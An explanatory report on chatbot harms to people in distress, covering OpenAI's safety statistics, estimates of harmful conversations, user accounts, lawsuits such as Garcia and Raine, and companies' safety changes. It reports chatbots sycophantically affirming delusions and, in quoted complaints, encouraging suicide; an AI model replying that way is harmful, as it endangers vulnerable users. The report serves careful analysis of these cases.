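OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its benchmark tests around cases its models were not yet handling well, and that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The score of 77% therefore does not mean that ChatGPT had been failing 23% of suicidal users. This matters even more for the test on delusions, psychosis and mania, where the score rose from 27% to 92%. A news report that ChatGPT had mishandled almost three-quarters of such conversations would be false.

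Only the 65% reduction describes real use. OpenAI didn't give the starting rate, so the share of poor replies could have fallen from 30% to 10.5%, or from 3% to about 1%. OpenAI also set the standards and chose the tests. Outside clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies to serious mental health situations, so their comparison with GPT-4o depends less on the company's own software.

### An estimate of harmful conversations

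Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to estimate how many harmful conversations took place across all chatbots. They first estimated the number of American users by assuming that 18% of ChatGPT's weekly users were American, then scaling up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI services. ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and the estimate of weekly American chatbot users grew from 34 million to 243 million.

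Next, they assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, or about 51,000 people a week in January 2024. Finally, they multiplied the number of conversations by an estimated share of undesirable replies, which they set at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

| Estimate for the United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
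| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, the number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds while the rate fell by almost half. Chatbots would sound more dangerous if a reporter quoted only the number, and safer if a company quoted only the rate. News reports and database counts can't distinguish a rise in the number from a rise in the rate, because they don't show how many conversations went well. But the estimate counts bad replies, and nobody knows how many users were harmed by them.

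The most important assumption is that ChatGPT's rates hold for every chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption became riskier as OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to 60%. Google had not released comparable data for Gemini by May 2026. Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers, had 45 million monthly users in 2025. ChatGPT's scores can't show whether Character.AI's characters became safer.

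The researchers also applied a worldwide figure from October 2025 to Americans as far back as January 2024. They assumed each relevant user had one relevant conversation a week, and used explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent as a proxy for a broader group of people seeking support. The total of 243 million weekly users equals roughly seven in ten Americans, and probably counts some people twice because they use more than one chatbot.

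The assumed reply rates are just as doubtful, because they come from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations. The 60% rate for 2024 is an assumption that predetermines the result for that year. If chatbots had failed in only 6% of ordinary conversations, the 2024 total would have been 240,000 instead of 2.4 million.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a consistent error matters less in comparisons between years. That is true if the tests exaggerated every model's failures equally, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether they did. The estimate assumes that undesirable replies fell from 60% to 8%, a drop of 87%. The clinicians who compared GPT-4o with the October model found a drop of 52%. With that figure, the estimated rate would still have fallen in 2025, but by less.

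The researchers estimated a 58.6% probability that use was growing while harm per conversation was falling, a 9.8% probability that harm per conversation was rising, and a 31.6% probability that the evidence was too weak to tell. These estimates depend on error margins that the researchers chose by judgement.

### Reports from users and families

Morrin and colleagues studied 185 accounts in which no journalist or lawyer had chosen the details. Users wrote 95 of them about themselves, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the other 90. The median age of the people affected was 35, and only 7% were under 18, whereas 21 of the 71 news articles that Chung and colleagues reviewed were about minors. Delusional beliefs appeared in 55% of the accounts, and four accounts included a death by suicide.

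Much of the harm in these accounts was serious but not fatal. Social isolation appeared in 57% of them, relationship breakdown in 33%, hospital admission in 21% and job loss in 17%. Deaths are overrepresented in lawsuits and news stories, so these accounts help fill a gap in the coverage.

But people chose to send in these accounts, so the percentages don't measure how common any outcome is among chatbot users. People whose experience resembled the cases in the news may have been more likely to send one in, which could have raised the share of accounts with delusions. The researchers describe their results as a preliminary safety signal.

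Even the percentages within the sample can mislead. The study reports an earlier psychiatric diagnosis in 32% of the accounts, but the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about earlier diagnoses. Among people writing about themselves, 55% mentioned one. The 32% figure therefore doesn't show that the other two-thirds or so had been well before.

Isolation appeared in 84% of the second-hand accounts but only 31% of the first-hand ones. Loss of insight, meaning that people did not recognise that they were ill, appeared in 60% of second-hand accounts and 22% of first-hand ones. People in the middle of a delusion may not notice these changes, or relatives may be more likely to report severe cases. But 20 users said that the chatbot had encouraged harm, compared with only one relative or friend, possibly because relatives had not seen the chats. A reporter who relies on a family's testimony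 may therefore learn a lot about how someone changed but little about what the chatbot wrote.

In the 86 accounts that gave a date, most of the harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April, and Morrin and colleagues note that ChatGPT gained memory across chats the same month. Either change could have contributed, but the dates alone aren't enough to separate their effects. The researchers point out that the pattern may also reflect growing use of chatbots. Another possible reason is that the survey opened in August 2025, when events from that spring and summer were fresh in people's minds.

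Two of the researchers have received funding from OpenAI for other mental health research, and another runs the support group that collected the accounts. The study discloses both interests and says OpenAI had no role in the work.

### Reporting duties in law

A legal duty to report harms could give regulators information that does not depend on news coverage or on who volunteers it. For example, the American road safety regulator has required companies to report certain self-driving car crashes since 2021, so Mengesha and colleagues could use official records, which showed 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They still had to estimate the distance driven, but concluded that the crash rate had fallen from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. They estimated a 91% probability that use was growing while the crash rate was falling, compared with 58.6% for the equivalent trend in chatbots.

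No comparable record exists for chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues describe two main reporting channels in the European Union's AI Act. Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems report serious incidents to national authorities, while providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" report to the EU's AI Office. Nobody has a mandate to combine or publish these reports. The researchers also say the legal definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would consider serious.

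American state laws cover even less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, apply to only a handful of developers of the most advanced models. Both laws cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, so they presumably would not cover a single suicide after chatbot use. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues had found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones.

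A broader duty would need a clear definition of an incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus on a definition as of July 2025. Their own includes near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. This would matter for chatbots because engineers could learn from a dangerous reply even if the user ignored it and so never appeared in a count of deaths. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers 29 criteria for describing incidents, and countries can adapt these criteria to their own laws.

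The EU also requires some companies to monitor their systems after release, but its rules don't say how to analyse the data. Two companies could therefore define distress or a bad reply differently and produce figures that nobody can compare. The California and New York laws don't require public disclosure of incident reports, so when a company reports a serious failure to a regulator, the public may still have to learn of it from a newspaper or a lawsuit.

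## What have the lawsuits alleged, and what has been established?

Lawsuits can force companies to hand over records that no reporter, researcher or regulator has seen, but little of that evidence is public. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided at trial whether a chatbot caused anyone's death or illness. Judges have mostly ruled on whether cases may continue and which court should hear them.

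### How allegations reach the news

A complaint must set out facts that would let the plaintiff win if true, but the lawyers don't have to prove them yet. When they suspect something about a company's software and can't confirm it, they write "on information and belief". The complaint over Sewell Setzer's death uses that phrase for its claim that Character.AI failed to enforce its guidelines, or allowed even worse content than the family had found. Reporters will probably shorten this to "the lawsuit alleges", the same words they would use for a message that anyone can read in a screenshot.

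Complaints usually become public when the lawyers file them, often with a press release, and the company's formal reply comes later. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, and OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November. In the three months between, reporters could quote the parents' legal account of how ChatGPT had failed, but OpenAI had not yet given its own account in court.

A company can also ask the judge to dismiss a case. The judge then assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy. In discovery, each side must give the other relevant documents and answer questions under oath. This is often the first real test of a technical claim, and it can come long after the press has reported the claim. Many cases settle before trial.

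### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died in February 2024. For about ten months he had talked to chatbots on Character.AI, most of them named after *Game of Thrones* characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google in October 2024. Her complaint alleges that the company designed human-like characters that drew him into sexual role-play and emotional dependence, and that it had no adequate response when he mentioned suicide.

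The best-known evidence is his last exchange with a character called Daenerys. The Nightly's *Lawsuit claims Character.AI is responsible for teen's suicide* quotes it from a screenshot in the complaint. He promised to come home to the character, which asked him to do so "as soon as possible". He asked what if he could come home right now, and it replied, "please do, my sweet king." None of these messages mentions death, and he is the first in the excerpt to say "come home".

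Later accounts often combine this exchange with earlier ones. An AFP story on SpaceDaily reports that when he struggled with suicidal thoughts, the character urged him to "come home". Garcia (2025) gave a Senate subcommittee much the same account in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*. But TRT World quotes a different conversation, in which the character told him not to talk like that and said it would not let him hurt himself. In another conversation, according to the complaint, the character asked whether he had a plan and, when he expressed a doubt about it, told him that this was no reason to hold back. That reply supports the claim that the character encouraged his suicide far better than the "come home" reply.

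A filter that checks each message for talk of suicide might have caught the reply about his plan, but "come home" would not have triggered it. To detect the danger in that phrase, the product would have needed to keep track of his earlier warnings, or to drop the persona when he first gave them.

The published excerpt may not be the whole exchange. Garcia testified that her son made other statements in the minutes before he died. Her lawyers had read them, but she had not been allowed to, because the company called them trade secrets. If he mentioned suicide in those statements, the usual retelling is closer to the truth than it appears from the excerpt.

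According to the complaint, Character.AI's users can edit a character's reply, and the word "edited" appears under some messages in the surviving chats from the boy's account. In those cases, his family could not see what the model had originally written. The lawyers believed that no one had edited the screenshots they printed, except where that label appears.

The complaint's account of the technology is also inconsistent. It attributes what the characters told Garcia's son to "deliberate programming decisions", but later describes how companies have moved from preset answers to systems that predict text from the user's input. Garcia likewise testified that his companion chatbot "was programmed to engage in sexual roleplay". The company may have permitted this without any engineer writing the replies.

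Other facts in the complaint would have complicated a trial. The boy was sleeping badly, and a therapist who did not know about the app had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. His parents had taken away his phone a few days before he died. The complaint attributes his poor sleep and illness to his use of Character.AI, but a jury would have had to consider whether he had turned to the app partly because he was already unwell.

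Character Technologies based its defence on free speech. AEI, an American think tank, quotes the company's argument that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech, even when the speech allegedly caused a minor's suicide. The company also argued that a victory for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive what the chatbots write.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, including claims against Google. She was not prepared to hold at this stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, according to an Associated Press story republished by the Free Speech Center at MTSU. Futurism reports that she dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

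Both the press and the lawyers simplified this ruling. The headline of The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025) refers to whether AI chatbots "have free speech rights", but the company had claimed rights for its users and protection for the output, not rights for the software itself. Garcia's lawyers wrote in Tech Justice Law's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the judge had reached the core issue of whether the language model was a defective product. She had allowed them to argue that it was, but had not decided the question. FIRE, a free speech group, criticises her constitutional analysis as cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and notes that the company had no automatic right to an immediate appeal.

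No higher court ever reviewed the question in this case. Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026 on confidential terms.

### Raine v. OpenAI

After Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user, died by suicide, his parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. They allege that OpenAI uses technology to block people who seek copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

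If this is correct, OpenAI could have intervened more forcefully, but doing so may not have been safer. Refusing to print song lyrics doesn't harm the person who asked, but cutting off a suicidal user could leave that person alone. To judge which approach was safer, internal tests comparing the two would be much better evidence than the existence of a blocking tool.

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published its admission that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. This supports one part of the family's account, that the safeguards could fail, but OpenAI was describing the product in general and did not say that this fault explained Raine's chats.

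In its answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, by the company's count, the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT about risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he first used it. The evidence the article describes for his earlier condition is therefore his own account to the chatbot, not a medical record. An earlier vulnerability doesn't necessarily excuse a company, because a product can make an existing danger worse.

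The figure of 100 referrals is compatible with the parents' allegation that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach", because a chatbot can do both in the same long conversation. Interpreting the figure would require knowing how many messages Raine sent expressing distress, because 100 referrals in response to 110 such messages would be very different from 100 in response to 1,000. It would also require a rule for counting replies that give a hotline number and then continue with something dangerous, since two people reading the same log in good faith could otherwise produce different counts.

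The company's figure suggests that ChatGPT often detected that he was in danger. If so, a more sensitive detector might not have helped much, and the more important questions would be what ChatGPT wrote after each referral and whether OpenAI should have brought in a person.

### The seven suits of November 2025

On 6 November 2025, lawyers filed seven more cases in California. Four concern the suicides of Zane Shamblin, Joseph Ceccanti, Joshua Enneking and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey. The plaintiffs in the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, survived. Irwin is the man whose mother asked ChatGPT to "self-report", and Brooks is the user who complained to OpenAI's support team.

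The lawyers asked a court to coordinate these cases with the Raines', so that one judge would manage them together before trial. In their memorandum, which accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), they blame five features of ChatGPT: persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, an insistence on continuing conversations, and constant availability. They had to emphasise the similarities between the cases because the court would coordinate them only if they shared questions of fact or law.

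This purpose seems to have affected how the memorandum describes the people. It attributes "harms such as AI-related delusional disorder" to ChatGPT in all eight cases, but that is not a recognised diagnosis. Irwin's doctors had found a severe manic episode. The memorandum applies the same phrase to Raine, although his parents had different lawyers and opposed the petition. A reporter who cited this court filing as evidence that Raine was delusional would be relying on other families' lawyers.

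The memorandum also mistakenly lists wrongful death among the claims of Madden and Irwin, who are both alive, and gives Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, reprinted the passage with the age of 26. These errors don't affect whether ChatGPT was defective, but they show that documents from court files can still need checking.

Some of its scientific claims go beyond the evidence. It states that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", but no reported case has established this. It also claims that human-like design foreseeably harms vulnerable people, citing a pilot study of using chatbots to reduce the psychological burden on young cancer patients. That study may discuss risks, but its title describes a test of possible benefits.

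A more important technical claim is that all eight cases involve "the same version" of ChatGPT, GPT-4o, and that the harms occurred in or after April 2025. OpenAI changed GPT-4o during that period and withdrew its most sycophantic update within days. Two people who used GPT-4o a month apart could therefore have talked to differently trained models, and each plaintiff would need to show which one they used.

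OpenAI supported coordination, and the court granted it on 3 February 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases after the hearing, but the written order lists 12 because the judge had no evidence that the lawyers had given proper notice of a thirteenth. The order also paused the cases until a new judge took over. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits at the time of a July hearing, that lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years.

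### Cases about violence

The killing of Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother led to two suits, one from her estate in state court and another from his estate in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the federal judge denied OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the second case. He ruled in April 2026 that the state case would not necessarily resolve all the claims. The ruling concerned the overlap between the cases and did not decide whether ChatGPT influenced the killing.

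Other cases concern what OpenAI knew about a dangerous user. A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI responds that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

In California, an anonymous woman alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her. She says OpenAI once deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, but later failed to suspend his access or warn the people named in his chats, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. In April 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked until a further hearing, as Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker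 to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports. The temporary order dealt with an urgent risk and did not establish that ChatGPT had made him delusional.

If OpenAI did flag the account, the relevant failure was not a lack of detection. The company's records could show what the flag meant, who saw it and why the man regained access. A news report that blamed only sycophancy would leave this out.

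### The state suits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October, and Texas on 23 October. These suits mostly accuse the company of misleading consumers, so the states may be able to win by showing that OpenAI made false or unfounded claims about safety, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

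Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight October complaints contain allegations about violence, delusions, bad medical and tax advice, children's data and autonomous agents that commit computer crimes, as well as suicide. The complaints cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and increase engagement. OpenAI denies that it aimed to hold users' attention, and proof that a model flattered them would not show that it did.

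The Texas petition alleges that ChatGPT falsely presents itself as having human emotions in order to earn users' trust, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026). It is easy to test whether ChatGPT presents itself this way, and chat logs already contain many claims of feelings by chatbots. Showing that it was designed to do so to earn trust requires evidence of what OpenAI's staff intended.

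*Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Texas wants up to $10,000 for each violation, a ban on minors using ChatGPT, and a court-appointed expert to approve new models. The ban would address only some of the alleged harm, because six of the seven people at the centre of the November 2025 suits were adults. An expert who checked new models for sycophancy could also protect adults.

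Attorney General Ken Paxton filed the suit during a close race for the US Senate. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, adds that Elon Musk, an OpenAI competitor, was helping to fund Paxton's campaign. These circumstances are a reason to read the petition carefully, but they don't make its allegations false.

### The private suits of October 2026

Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four private suits on the same day as the eight states. One concerns Mathias Habib, the 15-year-old in Lebanon. In Tech Justice Law (2026), his lawyers say that ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The full log could show who first raised the subject and whether his earlier questions had steered the model towards it. The lawyers also say that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. Even if that is correct, it does not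 prove that ChatGPT caused his death.

Two of the others, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege "AI-induced psychosis". Hill wanted to communicate with a dead loved one, and Works wanted a reliable source of information. The lawyers describe both as victims of manipulation, but the possible faults differ. A model that plays a dead relative may need stricter limits on personas, while one that confidently confirms false beliefs may need different training.

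A separate suit that month alleges a simpler mechanism. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents claim that the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing the medication that controlled their daughter's seizures. The chat log could be checked for the advice, and her medical records for whether she followed it and how she died. The parents would not have to prove that she became attached to the chatbot or that it was designed to hold her attention.

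### What the complaints and the news emphasise

Most of the news articles that Chung and colleagues coded blamed the AI system's behaviour, not the company or its design choices. In contrast, the complaints tend to present the harmful replies they quote as results of design decisions, because product liability depends on whether a product was defective. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the cases as applying traditional legal theories to a new technology.

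The complaints are therefore often more specific than news reports about which features should change. But lawyers have reason to plead every feature that might count as a defect, and they don't have to rank them. The November memorandum lists constant availability alongside sycophancy, although almost every website is available at all hours. A journalist who repeats the whole list doesn't tell readers that the evidence is much stronger for some items than for others.

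The table compares some of the main allegations against OpenAI with what is publicly known.

| Allegation | What is established | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI made ChatGPT sycophantic to foster dependence | An April 2025 update was markedly sycophantic, as OpenAI admits | Whether dependence was a goal; whether sycophancy injured these users |
| Memory deepened users' dependence | ChatGPT can use past chats and saved notes | Which memories, if any, shaped the replies in each case |
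| Human-like mannerisms misled users | Chatbots often claim to have feelings | Whether a plainer style would have changed what happened |
| OpenAI failed to stop conversations about self-harm | OpenAI admits that safeguards can weaken in long chats | What happened in each conversation; whether cutting it off would have been safer |
| OpenAI tested its models too little | No test tracked sycophancy before the April update | Whether staff knew of other dangers and released models anyway |

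News stories sometimes get the law wrong as well. TRT World states that Section 230, a law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, protects companies like Character.AI. Garcia's lawyers disputed that because the company's own model generated the characters' replies. Her case ended before any court decided whether Section 230 applied.

### What discovery could reveal

Lawyers in the November suits estimated that preparing the eight cases would require testimony from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, along with terabytes of records. Some of these records could contain answers to questions that can't be settled from a transcript alone.

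For each conversation, OpenAI may be able to show which version of the model replied, what hidden instructions and saved memories it received, and how the safety classifiers scored the messages. Reporters could write only that Soelberg "appeared" to have used ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI's records could show whether he had, and whether a saved note affected any of the replies the reporters quoted. The records could also show whether a classifier flagged Irwin's conversations before his mother read them.

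Internal minutes, emails and test results could help settle the argument about engagement by showing whether companies counted longer conversations in a new model's favour, and whether anyone objected. Researchers who study chat logs can only infer companies' motives from the model's behaviour.

OpenAI may not have kept all of these records, and courts will also need medical records and testimony from people who knew the user.

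The public may see only part of the evidence. According to the November memorandum, the litigation will likely involve complex protective orders, which restrict who may read confidential material. If lawyers release a few damaging emails, reporters may not be able to see the surrounding documents. Such secrecy kept even Garcia from reading some of her own son's messages.

### What settlements leave unknown

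A settlement doesn't show that the plaintiff's account was right. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because it wants to avoid legal fees or the publicity of a trial. The Garcia settlement included no finding on whether the chatbot's persona, a missing safeguard or something else contributed to the boy's death, and it didn't make public the messages his mother had tried to see.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the company as blaming high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The bankruptcy doesn't show that any of the claims against the company were true, because a company can run short of money while still disputing the claims against it.

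Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety and users' chat data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) reports that Disney had offered $20 million for a licence to the technology. The chat records could help investigators learn what went wrong in cases that never reached trial, but they also contain private conversations, many of them with children.

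## How did AI companies respond, and which failures did they address?

AI companies changed their products well before any court could test the allegations against them. Some changes alter the model's replies, some help the product detect signs of danger and alert someone, and others limit who can use a feature. OpenAI has published the most about its changes, and the table lists the main ones it made after the Raine family sued in August 2025. Each event in the third column came before the change in its row but did not necessarily prompt it.

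| Change | Date | What came before | Failure it addresses | Published effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending sensitive messages to a different model | Tests from September 2025 | The Raine suit | Poor replies to people in distress | None apparent |
| Parental controls, with alerts | Autumn 2025 | The Raine suit | Warnings that reach no adult | None apparent |
| Retraining on distress, delusions and emotional reliance | 3 October 2025 | The Raine suit, though work had already begun | Sycophancy and poor crisis replies | 65% to 80% fewer replies below OpenAI's standards |
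| Withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | February 2026 | Seven suits that blamed the model | Sycophancy and attachment | None apparent |
| Wider criteria for telling the police | Before and after February 2026 | Partly the Tumbler Ridge attack | Unheeded warnings of violence | None apparent |
| Alerts to a contact chosen by an adult user | 7 May 2026 | Suits over adults' deaths | Warnings that reach nobody else | None apparent |
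| Safety summaries | 14 May 2026 | The first American suits over Tumbler Ridge | Danger spread over many messages or chats | Safer replies in OpenAI's own difficult tests |

### Changes to the model

The October 2025 update dealt most directly with what ChatGPT writes to people in distress. OpenAI retrained the model using detailed guides to good and bad replies. It also revised its written rules, under which the model should now avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, respect users' relationships with other people, and watch for indirect signs of suicide risk.

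In an example OpenAI published, a user complains that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The new model replies sympathetically but says plainly that no aircraft can do this. By contrast, ChatGPT had told Jacob Irwin that his physics was sound and that he was fine. Unlike adding a hotline number, training a model to contradict delusions addresses sycophancy.

OpenAI reported its largest improvement in emotional reliance, meaning attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The company estimated that replies of this kind that fell below its standards dropped by about 80% in real use. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesirable replies. The figures have different baselines and don't contradict each other, but a headline with only the first would make the improvement look almost twice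 as large. Neither measures whether fewer people came to harm.

The company also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models. This partly fixes the release process that let through the sycophantic update of April 2025.

Withdrawing a model is a less targeted measure. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days because many complained, and finally retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Withdrawal ends users' exposure to a model's faults even if nobody has identified them, but the next model can develop the same faults in training.

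OpenAI's safety summaries of May 2026 are notes that help ChatGPT take account of warning signs from earlier chats. A separate model writes them. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI gave the notes an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note could affect ChatGPT's replies in later chats. In ordinary conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with the notes and without them.

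So far, the work covers only self-harm and harm to others. The summaries may not address a delusion that grows over dozens of chats without any mention of suicide or violence. Many accounts of AI-associated delusions describe this pattern.

### Routing and alerts

A company can also leave a model unchanged and send certain messages to a different one. About a week after the Raine suit was filed, OpenAI announced that it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. In the company's tests, such models had followed safety guidelines more consistently. *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025), an article in the trade magazine THE Journal, accurately linked the planned improvements to safeguards that weaken in long conversations.

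OpenAI had begun testing the router by late September. After strong reactions from GPT-4o users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system switches models only temporarily and for individual messages (quoted in Willison, 2025). By October, OpenAI was sending many of these messages to GPT-5 Instant instead, so that users would get a helpful answer sooner.

Routing can improve a reply only if the system detects the user's distress, so a cheerful message from someone who has not slept for two nights might stay with the ordinary model. Routing also makes reporting errors more likely, because one conversation can now contain replies from several models, and a journalist may wrongly attribute all of them to the model the user selected.

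Some ChatGPT safety features can alert another person when a user may be at risk. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can't read the conversations, but they may receive a message if automated systems and human reviewers find possible signs of acute distress, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a similar option for adults. A user nominates a friend, relative or carer, who may receive a notification if the user discusses self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces a trusted contact safety feature in ChatGPT*.

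These features address a gap, because a chatbot can repeat a helpline number many times without anyone else learning that the user is in danger. But they only work if people set them up, and someone who hides suicidal thoughts from family, as the woman in NPR's story did, might not nominate anyone.

### Limits on access

Parental controls and the age estimates that ChatGPT began using in January 2026 treat young users differently without necessarily changing the underlying model. Character.AI went further, announcing on 29 October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued it, that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. It cited news reports and questions from regulators, including about how such chat might affect teenagers even when its content filters worked perfectly.

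That reasoning is unusually precise because it treats a user's continuing relationship with a persona as a possible problem, separate from any single harmful message. A ban is a sensible precaution if the company can't make the relationship safe, but it doesn't show that the relationship caused any death. The ban works only if the company can tell who is under 18.

In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document permitted the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed those passages. Later that month it said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers or engage them in inappropriate romantic talk. In January 2026 it announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. The reporters had found the written policy,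 so they could identify the fault without guessing from a transcript, and Meta's first fix was to change that policy.

Age limits can't protect adults, who make up most of the people in the accounts Morrin and colleagues studied. Retraining a model can help users of any age, including teenagers the company has mistaken for adults.

In December 2025, Anthropic described a classifier that scans conversations with Claude for signs of suicide risk and triggers a banner showing where to find help. It also tested its models on multi-turn conversations, where they replied appropriately less often than they did to single messages. By May 2026, Google had published no figures for Gemini comparable to OpenAI's, so outsiders can't tell whether Gemini's replies to people in distress have improved.

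### The Tumbler Ridge case

The attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, led to a different kind of change because OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier. Its automated system did so in June 2025, for "gun violence activity and planning" according to one of the lawsuits. Human reviewers then considered whether to ban the account and whether to tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company banned the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral to the police.

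The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching repeat offenders missed. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, before dying by suicide. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI found the second account after the attacker's name became public and shared it with the police.

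The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack, and that the company acknowledged it had considered referring the attacker to police the year before. According to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the victims' lawyers, about a dozen employees reviewed the attacker's ChatGPT activity and some wanted to contact the police. The lawyers also say OpenAI explained that referring users too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. This concern is reasonable, since many people write about violence in fiction or in anger, but how much it matters here depends on what the attacker had written.

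Fortune (2026) reports that in March the parents of a critically wounded girl sued in British Columbia, alleging that OpenAI knew of a planned attack. In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police, and the following week seven families sued in a federal court in San Francisco. On 2 September, students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed another 30 complaints.

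The September complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended a referral and that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. The claim that Lehane or someone under him made the decision rests on "information and belief". Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part and denied that public relations played any role. The statements Bond quotes do not address whether any investigators recommended a referral.

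The province of British Columbia filed its own suit against OpenAI in California on 21 September. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said it sued in California because "the decision not to report, happened in California" (Strickland, 2026, *B.C. Government Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI in California Court*). On this account, the failure was in the company's escalation procedure, not in the model.

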